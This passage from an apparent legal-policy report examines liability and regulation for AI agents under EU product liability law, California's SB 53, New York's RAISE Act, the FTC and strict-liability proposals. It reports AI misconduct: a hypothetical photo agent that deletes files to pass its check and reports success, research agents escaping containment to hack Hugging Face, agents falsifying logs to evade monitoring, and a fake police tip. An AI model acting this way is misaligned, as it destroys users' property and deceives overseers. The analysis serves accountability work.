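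Article 18 also lets member states keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Lanphear and colleagues. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany for genetically engineered products. A developer whose agent injures someone in Finland could therefore be liable even if no scientist could have found the defect.

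### A consumer's deleted photographs

Suppose a woman in Cologne subscribes in 2027 to a new AI agent that sorts family photographs into folders by date. The agent's success check passes when no unsorted files remain. About 3,000 of her photographs have no date, so the agent deletes them, empties the recycle bin and reports that it has finished. The developer tested how accurately the agent sorts photographs, but not whether it would delete them to pass the check.

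She first has to show that the new law applies. The agent is software that a company supplied commercially, and it was released in 2027, after the law began to apply. If the developer had released it in November 2026, the old rules would apply unless a later update changed the agent so substantially that it counted as a new product.

Next, she has to show damage that the directive covers. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that consumers can now claim for lost data. She could not claim for the photographs if she also used them in her work as a freelance designer, although the directive does cover a laptop used for both purposes. If a recovery firm charges €900 to restore the files, she can claim that amount. If she has a free backup, she has probably lost nothing that the directive compensates. Compensation for distress depends on national law, and German law generally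 reserves it for injuries to a person's body, health or freedom, so she is unlikely to receive anything for the photographs' sentimental value.

A record on her laptop showing that the agent deleted the files should make the claim plausible. She can then ask the court to order the developer to disclose the agent's log, the success check and complaints from other customers. If the developer then refuses to hand over the check, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

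If the developer cooperates, she can argue that deleting photographs during a sorting job is an obvious malfunction. The developer may answer that customers let the agent remove duplicates, so deletion was a normal function and the agent merely chose the wrong files. She should be able to rebut this with the log and the check, because the files were not duplicates and deleting them made the check pass. She does not have to prove specification gaming, because it is enough that the public is entitled to expect a photograph organiser not to destroy the photographs. Once she has established the defect, the court will presume causation, because lost files are the typical result of an agent that deletes them wrongly.

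The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence that her disk had failed or that she had emptied the bin herself. It might also ask the court to reduce the award because she kept no backup, although a judge may not regard that as fault in an ordinary consumer. The development risk defence should fail because agents' tendency to cheat their checks was widely known by 2027, and testing the agent on a folder of undated photographs would probably have exposed this form of cheating.

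She should therefore recover the €900, but few people would go to court for so little. The directive allows collective actions, in which a consumer organisation sues on behalf of many people. If the agent had done the same to 5,000 customers, their claims would total €4.5 million.

### Harm outside the directive

The directive covers only harm to natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. The harm can be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or the loss of private data. Damage to property used only for work is excluded. Purely financial loss is also excluded, so ActuIA concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will not be liable under these rules for money the agent loses. The directive's ban on contracts that limit liability does not apply to such losses, because it protects only claims that the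 directive covers.

Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI even if they had been in force in July 2026, because Hugging Face is a company and the attack affected business systems and data. OpenAI had also never placed on the market the internal research model that carried out most of the attack.

That last point might not protect every developer. The directive also covers a product that a company puts into service, which means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. Suppose a laboratory in Paris ran an internal agent that escaped and destroyed a private individual's files. The owner of the files could argue that the laboratory had put the agent into service. The laboratory would reply that testing an unfinished model is not yet using it, and no court has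 decided the point. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies harm during testing, before commercial deployment, as one of the issues that have revived the European debate about liability.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law for some of these cases, the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. The directive would have applied to claims based on fault and covered companies and financial losses wherever national law did. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main tools as court orders for evidence, lighter requirements of proof and a presumption of causation.

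The presumption addressed the hardest part of a claim about a missing test, which is proving what the test would have changed. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, such as by carelessly leaving out a test, and showed that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the fault influenced the output, provided this was reasonably likely. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

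National governments showed little interest in the proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The European Parliament's internal market committee called it "premature and unnecessary", according to Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". This came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

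Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). National fault laws differ anyway, so this is a weak reason for having no common rules and a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every country. The overlap with the new product liability rules is a better reason for withdrawal, because an injured consumer who can claim without proving fault seldom needs help proving it. Axel Voss, the German MEP who led Parliament's work on the proposal, acknowledged the overlap but thought enough "loopholes" remained to justify going ahead.

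The attack on Hugging Face fell within one of those loopholes, and in October 2026 Parliament debated the issue again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims, so her argument is less persuasive for them than for regulators.

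For now, companies and people with purely financial losses have to rely mainly on contracts and national fault law, which varies widely. French law lets a claimant recover for almost any kind of loss caused by another person's fault, including purely financial loss. German negligence law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property, so a business that lost only money because of an AI agent would usually have no negligence claim.

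Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in the *chicken plague* case (1968) that once a claimant proves that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer and caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. The claimant was a farmer whose birds died after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine. If a badly trained robot destroyed a German warehouse's stock, the warehouse could use this rule against the developer, which would then have to justify its testing. The rule would have helped Hugging Face less, because it concerns products that a manufacturer has released, and a court would have to extend it to a model still being tested.

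## Penalties and orders sought by regulators

Hugging Face could not have claimed under the EU's product liability rules, but a regulator can act against a developer even when no victim has a claim. The regulator has to show that the developer breached a statutory duty, misled people about its product or treated consumers unfairly. It usually doesn't have to show that anyone was injured or that a missing test would have prevented the harm.

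This removes the hardest part of the hospital patient's case. If a statute had required the developer to test its agent for unread closures, a regulator could have sought a penalty as soon as the company released the agent without the test. Penalties normally go to the government, so the patient would gain little directly, but the patient's lawyer could use any documents the investigation made public.

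However, few statutes require such a test. The main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU focus on very large risks, and the two American laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, and manages the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, but the Act does not prescribe any particular test.

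It does not mention specification gaming either. It covers such behaviour by implication, and only when the behaviour could contribute to a catastrophe, for example because a model evades its developer's control.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

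Under California's first AI safety law, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake.

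California might have invoked another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, because some of the agents had falsified the records of their own actions. The Act excludes evaluations designed to produce such deception, but OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking. The state would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would have been difficult because the falsifications METR found were small tests.

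According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the Act, which it had once opposed. The legislature does not appear to have done so by early December. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change how the Act defines the models and developers it covers, but it does not have to review the definition of an incident.

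### New York's RAISE Act

Ziosi (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere. New York has already adopted much of SB 53's text in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

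The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules. It may consider further publication requirements, so it might be able to make developers disclose more about their tests without a new statute.

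The RAISE Act gives injured people no right to sue under it, but it leaves their other claims intact. It also preserves a developer's ability to blame another "person, entity, or factor" for the harm. A developer might argue that "factor" includes the model's own autonomy, a defence that California's section 1714.46 forbids.

### The EU's duties for the largest models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A developer that ran no test for a well-documented kind of misbehaviour would struggle to show that its methods reflected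 the state of the art.

The Act's preamble mentions unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", though the Act does not name specification gaming. The code of practice for these models lists misalignment with human intent among the tendencies that signatories should consider. A developer could still argue that cheating on office tasks is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk has to affect the EU market significantly.

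The EU duty to report incidents is broader than the duty in the American laws. Serious incidents include serious harm to one person's health or to property, so a year of untreated cancer could qualify if the hospital's agent ran on one of these models. The developer must report a serious incident without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these provisions.

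| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Evaluate with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing |
| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
| Specification gaming | By implication, if catastrophic | By implication, if catastrophic | By implication, if it poses a systemic risk |
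| Enforcer | California attorney general | New York attorney general; Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Regulators could more easily have applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

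Separate rules require developers to test "high-risk" systems before sale. These rules would probably apply to the hospital agent if it counted as medical software that needs outside approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 for such products, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

### The FTC's unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a much older law that has no threshold for computing power. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

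1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The hospital agent's release seems to satisfy all three. A missed cancer is a substantial injury, and the FTC could act before one occurred because the injury need only be likely. Patients cannot avoid the danger because they don't know which software handles their results. The benefits of releasing the agent without the test are an earlier launch and a saving that may be as little as tens of thousands of dollars. The FTC would not have to prove that the test would have saved a particular patient, but it would need evidence that untested release made injury likely. A developer whose agent rarely misbehaved could dispute that.

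A case about running an untested agent inside a company would be harder for the FTC. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer. Those victims could hardly have avoided the attack, but the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers. The agency has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, though people whose passwords the agents used would fit the term better. OpenAI would cite the benefit of learning how well its models can hack, but it could have learned this with better isolation.

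The FTC has treated a lack of testing as part of an unfair practice. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without first checking its accuracy, and that staff wrongly accused customers. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, so no court ruled on the theory.

Deception is often easier to prove, because the FTC compares what a company said with what it did. In a case that became final in 2025, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. If the hospital agent's developer had called its product "rigorously tested for clinical use", the missing test could make that statement misleading. A developer that said nothing about testing would avoid this deception claim but could still face an unfairness claim.

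The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but a company that breaks an FTC order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. These orders must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because it did not specify what the company had to do. An order to "test adequately" would probably fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to specify the behaviour to test for and the test conditions.

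### Investigations since the Hugging Face intrusion

The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean report on coverage in The New York Times. No complaint from that inquiry appears to have become public by early December. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's policy of not burdening AI innovation. It may therefore be reluctant to bring a broad case about testing.

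The states have moved faster. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 as part of an investigation into the intrusion, but does not appear to have announced a result. Axios reports that other attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, which may also help private claimants. California's attorney general issued a subpoena on 1 October and sued OpenAI in November.

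Florida's case is broader and began before the intrusion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of "designing, offering, and maintaining a dangerous product without adequate safety testing". It calls this an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection statute and separately alleges that OpenAI misled people by claiming to test adequately. Its negligence claim also alleges inadequate testing.

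Florida's statute lets the state seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so the total could be very large if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation. But the state will probably have to prove that the testing was inadequate, not just that some users were harmed.

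*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to the state's courts in September. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It also wants minors kept off ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state's motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. The state also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed the kind of restraint Florida wants. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports the attorney general's view that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology.

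The request to halt development looks difficult to win. The complaint is mainly about what ChatGPT does to its users in Florida, whereas OpenAI develops its models mostly elsewhere. Publicly supporting a slowdown is also not consent to a court order, and a judge would have to define "independent safety guardrails" precisely enough for OpenAI to obey. The requests about minors and misleading safety claims are much closer to the complaint. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

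The White House has also made demands, although it prefers lawsuits to new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that delayed notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". The instruction appears to have no statute or fine behind it, but as far as is known it remains in place alongside the voluntary White House Accord. A company that ignored the instruction might lose government goodwill, and a claimant could cite it as evidence that prompt reporting was expected.

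### Publishing a testing policy and testing well

Under SB 53, a developer that promises twelve evaluations in its framework and runs eleven has probably failed to follow its framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that releases a similar agent, promises two evaluations and runs both has complied, although it tested much less.

That gives developers a reason to promise little. Publication limits this somewhat, because customers, journalists and competitors can see when a framework is thin. The Act also requires developers to describe how they incorporate industry best practices, but they can do so in a few cautious sentences. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and the state's new office could press for more. Neither law ties penalties to the quality of the tests.

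A draft of California's SB 53 went further, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The audits would only have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, so the second developer would still have passed.

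The EU's state-of-the-art requirement avoids this problem because a developer cannot lower the standard by promising less. However, it is unclear what the standard requires, so developers and the Commission will have to settle that case by case.

### Whether it pays not to look

정 reports that lawyers consider it easier to hold a company responsible for a risk it knew about and left alone than for behaviour it did not expect, so a developer may prefer not to know about risks. A regulator that punished only known risks would make testing legally dangerous.

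Suppose a test costs $400,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a problem that would cost $5 million to fix. The expected cost of looking is

$400,000 + 0.2 × $5,000,000 = $1.4 million

If the developer is penalized only for knowingly releasing a dangerous agent, it can avoid both the penalty and the $1.4 million by skipping the test. Even if it were certain to be fined $1 million for skipping the test, it would still be $400,000 better off. These penalties alone give developers too little reason to test, though many real developers will test anyway because they also lose customers and face injury claims when their agents fail.

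Incident reporting has the same weakness. Under both American laws, the deadline depends on what the developer has learned, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report. If a chance alert had not led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the intrusion, the company might have learned of it from the victim.

One remedy is to treat a company as knowing what a careful company would have found out. Florida's "should have known" standard does this, and so does the US Consumer Product Safety Commission when it decides whether a manufacturer reported a dangerous product on time. But the regulator then has to prove what a reasonable investigation would have discovered, which brings back much of the dispute about causation that enforcement was supposed to avoid.

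Mandatory testing works better because a developer that skips the test breaks the law, whatever the test would have found. But developers may train their models to pass a test named in a statute. A good result on one test can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's planted-loophole test but misbehaved in the British government's exercises. A legislature would do better to require tests in the conditions where customers will use the agent, with some checks hidden from the model, and to make developers show how often their reviewers catch known examples of gaming.

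Outside auditors can help if they choose some of the tests and can inspect the reward, the logs and the model, but they add little if they only confirm that the developer followed its own procedure. A developer that pays its auditors can replace demanding ones, so a regulator should appoint the auditors or at least approve them.

Reducing penalties for companies that look for violations would weaken the remaining incentive to stay ignorant of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a penalty for companies that find a violation through regular audits, report it within 21 days and correct it promptly. An AI regulator could do the same for a developer that found reward hacking, reported it and fixed the agent before release. The reduction should not apply to the patient's damages, since the patient did not choose how carefully the developer checked the agent.

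## Strict liability: the case for and against

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however carefully the developer tested it. The hospital patient would not have to prove breach, so nobody would argue about which test a careful developer would have run, what it would have cost or what it would have found.

The patient would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm and that the rule covers that kind of harm. The model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* makes a person who carries on an activity such as blasting liable for any injury it proximately causes, "regardless of the amount of care used". Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for blasting in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling* (2009), but according to the opinion in Open Casebook, it sent the case back because the parties disputed whether the blasting had damaged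 the Dyers' property.

Under strict liability, causation would be much simpler for the patient to prove. The patient would have to show only what would have happened if the agent had not closed the file unread. Of the four estimates that were multiplied to get 0.52 in the negligence claim, only the last, the 0.9 for avoidance, would remain. The developer could still argue that the cancer was already untreatable.

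### The rule for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable although he had not been careless himself. The modern version is section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces in its teaching materials. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

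1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not "one of common usage".

Deven Desai, a professor of business law, thinks AI programs probably qualify for strict liability. His article, republished by Factkeepers as *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), suggests applying the rule to a company that loses control of software it meant to keep isolated. Desai adds that AI companies' warnings would help a claimant, including the risks Anthropic described when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

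The hospital agent probably does not qualify for strict liability. Courts usually refuse to impose it if reasonable care would remove most of the danger. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful maintenance and handling would have prevented the leak. A better reward and a check on closed files would also remove much of the danger from the hospital agent.

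Hugging Face would have a better argument, since few companies run large groups of agents on hacking tasks with safeguards switched off. But its best evidence of negligence would weaken its strict liability claim. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack by cutting off the network, the activity was not highly dangerous when done carefully. If OpenAI instead argued that the agents had escaped despite every reasonable precaution, it would strengthen the case for strict liability. Hugging Face could plead both claims and rely on whichever one the evidence supported.

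The result also depends on how broadly the court describes the activity. More than a billion people use AI, so "using AI" is common. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats gas mains and electric wires as common because most people are connected to them, even though only a few companies operate them. A developer could make the same argument about a popular chatbot. The argument would not work for an internal research model that no customer has used. Desai thinks a strict liability claim is strongest against rogue AI that is not available to most people.

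Section 20 covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. Staff time and stolen credentials may not count, so Hugging Face could meet both conditions and still recover little. No American court appears to have applied the rule to an AI system.

### Harm that no provable precaution would have prevented

Weil's main objection to negligence is that the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that declining to build the system does not count as a reasonable precaution. Under negligence, victims therefore bear the loss if a system is dangerous even after every reasonable test.

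To illustrate the effect on a developer's decision to test, suppose that a test costs $400,000, that a developer who runs it is never negligent, and that claimants win every case the law allows. The table gives the developer's expected cost, including damages.

| Case | Negligence: skip the test | Negligence: run it | Strict liability: skip the test | Strict liability: run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
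| A. Test cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 2% to 0.5% | $1 million | $400,000 | $1 million | $650,000 |
| B. Test cuts the chance of a $100 million loss from 2% to 1.5% | $0 | $400,000 | $2 million | $1.9 million |
| C. Same as A, but the developer has only $25 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $525,000 |
| D. Same as A, but the developer has only $15 million | $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $475,000 |

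In case A, testing saves the developer money under both negligence and strict liability. Case B supports Weil. Skipping the test is careless, but the test would have prevented only one accident in four, so under negligence each claimant loses on causation and the developer never pays. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so testing costs it less than skipping the test.

Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases the product. After the test in case A, a 0.5% chance of a $50 million loss remains, which is an expected harm of $250,000. If the release would earn $100,000 after the cost of the test, a developer under a negligence rule would go ahead, and the victims would bear the expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would bear it instead and would expect to lose $150,000 on the release.

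The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues in a commentary that strict liability would not be unfair to developers, since it would "merely require them to pay for the harm they cause". Strict liability would also weaken the incentive not to look for problems, because a developer that knew nothing about the behaviour would still have to pay. Some of that incentive would remain, since documents showing that the developer knew about the behaviour could still expose it to punitive damages.

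### Losses larger than the developer could pay

Cases C and D show a limit of strict liability. Weil argues in Noema magazine that once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse an accident could be, because it cannot pay more. In case D, neither rule makes testing worthwhile.

In case C, strict liability gives the developer a weaker incentive to test than negligence does. Under negligence, running the test ends the developer's liability and saves it $500,000. Under strict liability, the test only reduces expected damages from $500,000 to $125,000, and the $375,000 saved is less than the test costs. Strict liability therefore works best when the claimant's difficulty is proof, and can weaken the incentive to test when the developer is short of money.

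Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, to account for losses that no company or insurer could cover. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss and its developer has $50 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $5 million of it. If there is also a 1% chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, punitive damages of $9.5 billion after that accident would add the missing $95 million to the developer's expected liability.

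Weil acknowledges that this would require a large change in the law. Punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) offers partial support. The US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million of harm, Weil's award would be 95 times the compensation.

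The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the chance of a smaller accident in the example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the necessary award would be $95 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly then. Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller accidents would also reduce that risk.

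### Proposals to make developers strictly liable

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has written a bill that any state could adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) declares the development, training and release of the most capable models abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to decide whether these activities meet the test in section 20.

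The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and only when a model causes at least one of these harms:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability mainly on the ground that proving negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden" when design and safety decisions are kept private within a few laboratories. That overstates the difficulty, because claimants can obtain much of the evidence about those decisions through discovery, but few could afford an analysis like METR's of the Hugging Face attack.

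The bill would not help the patient if no one else were harmed, but it adds up deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over any 12 months. If the agent left three patients seriously ill at each of 200 hospitals in a year, the total of 600 would pass the threshold. A developer whose agent injured 499 people would owe nothing under the bill, though the victims could still sue for negligence. The bill also exempts most hospitals and other businesses that use a model, and voids contracts that make these users cover the developer's liability.

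Under the bill FLI published in July 2026, a covered developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for catastrophes involving that model or its derivatives, but only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The foreseeability limit would bring back part of the argument that strict liability is supposed to avoid. No state appears to have enacted the bill.

US Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If the bill covered the hospital agent, the patient could win without mentioning the missing test. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted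 News Service, describes the text as a discussion draft, and she does not appear to have formally introduced it by early December.

### The case against

Strict liability may discourage products that do more good than harm. Suppose hospital staff would miss 60 of every 1,000 abnormal results and the agent misses 40, including 30 that staff would have caught. The agent also catches 50 that staff would have missed, so 20 more patients get an alert overall. The developer may have to compensate the 30 patients who would have been better off with staff, but it receives nothing from the 50 patients the agent helped. Because hospitals will pay for fewer missed results, the developer can recover some of that value through the price, but probably not all of it.

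Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warns that tort liability could bring the growth of the software industry "to a dramatic halt". Ball notes that software developers have long avoided most tort claims, partly because it is hard to say what standard of care applies to them. That uncertainty is a reason to worry about negligence, but not about strict liability, which doesn't require a standard of care. The remaining concern about strict liability is that developers would have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

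Small developers would find the cost of strict liability hardest to bear. A large company can spread a $3 million award across thousands of customers, but the same award might close a start-up. FLI's bill largely avoids this problem by covering only the biggest developers, but a general rule would not. Large companies might also move risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. FLI's bill is meant to prevent that by covering any company that manages the developer's work from day to day.

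Insurance could help small developers if insurers would sell it at a reasonable price. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is in policies that neither include nor exclude it. Insurers have therefore barely begun to price this risk. They would also struggle to spread it, because a fault in one widely used model could injure people at thousands of businesses in the same week.

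Weil proposes that legislatures require developers to carry insurance, with the amount rising with a system's dangerous capabilities. An insurer could then refuse to cover a model until it had seen convincing tests, which would restore some of the incentive missing in cases C and D. But if no insurer would offer cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. American law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring private insurance, adding a fund paid for by all reactor operators, and capping total liability. The cap makes the risk insurable but leaves losses above it to the victims or the government.

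Other opponents, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules, according to Stanciuc. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that describes strict liability better than negligence, under which creators are liable only if they were careless. Douglas also reports that a July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI found that judges mostly relied on existing doctrines. This suggests that courts can handle such cases, but it does not show that injured people win when they should.

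Perhaps the best argument for keeping negligence, made in a Lawfare commentary, is that it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. A strict liability suit can end without anyone explaining who chose the reward or why nobody tested it. Other developers would then learn less from the accident, and the public would not know whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

Anat Lior, a law professor whom Douglas interviewed, would apply strict liability now and expects the law to move to negligence once developers have found the AI equivalents of seat belts and airbags. Lior compares today's developer to the owner of a tiger, who must pay if the tiger escapes and bites someone, whatever precautions they took.

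The comparison suits an escaped research agent better than a hospital tool. Hugging Face received no benefit from the experiment that led to the attack and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. The hospital's patients may benefit from faster results, and careful testing could remove much of the tool's danger. Strict liability therefore seems reasonable for uncommon experiments with dangerous agents, while negligence and product liability would still govern ordinary products.

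### Hacking by agents and the Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would keep the fault requirement. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would face civil and criminal liability for hacking by its agent if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. A separate rule would cover those who operate an agent knowing that it would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

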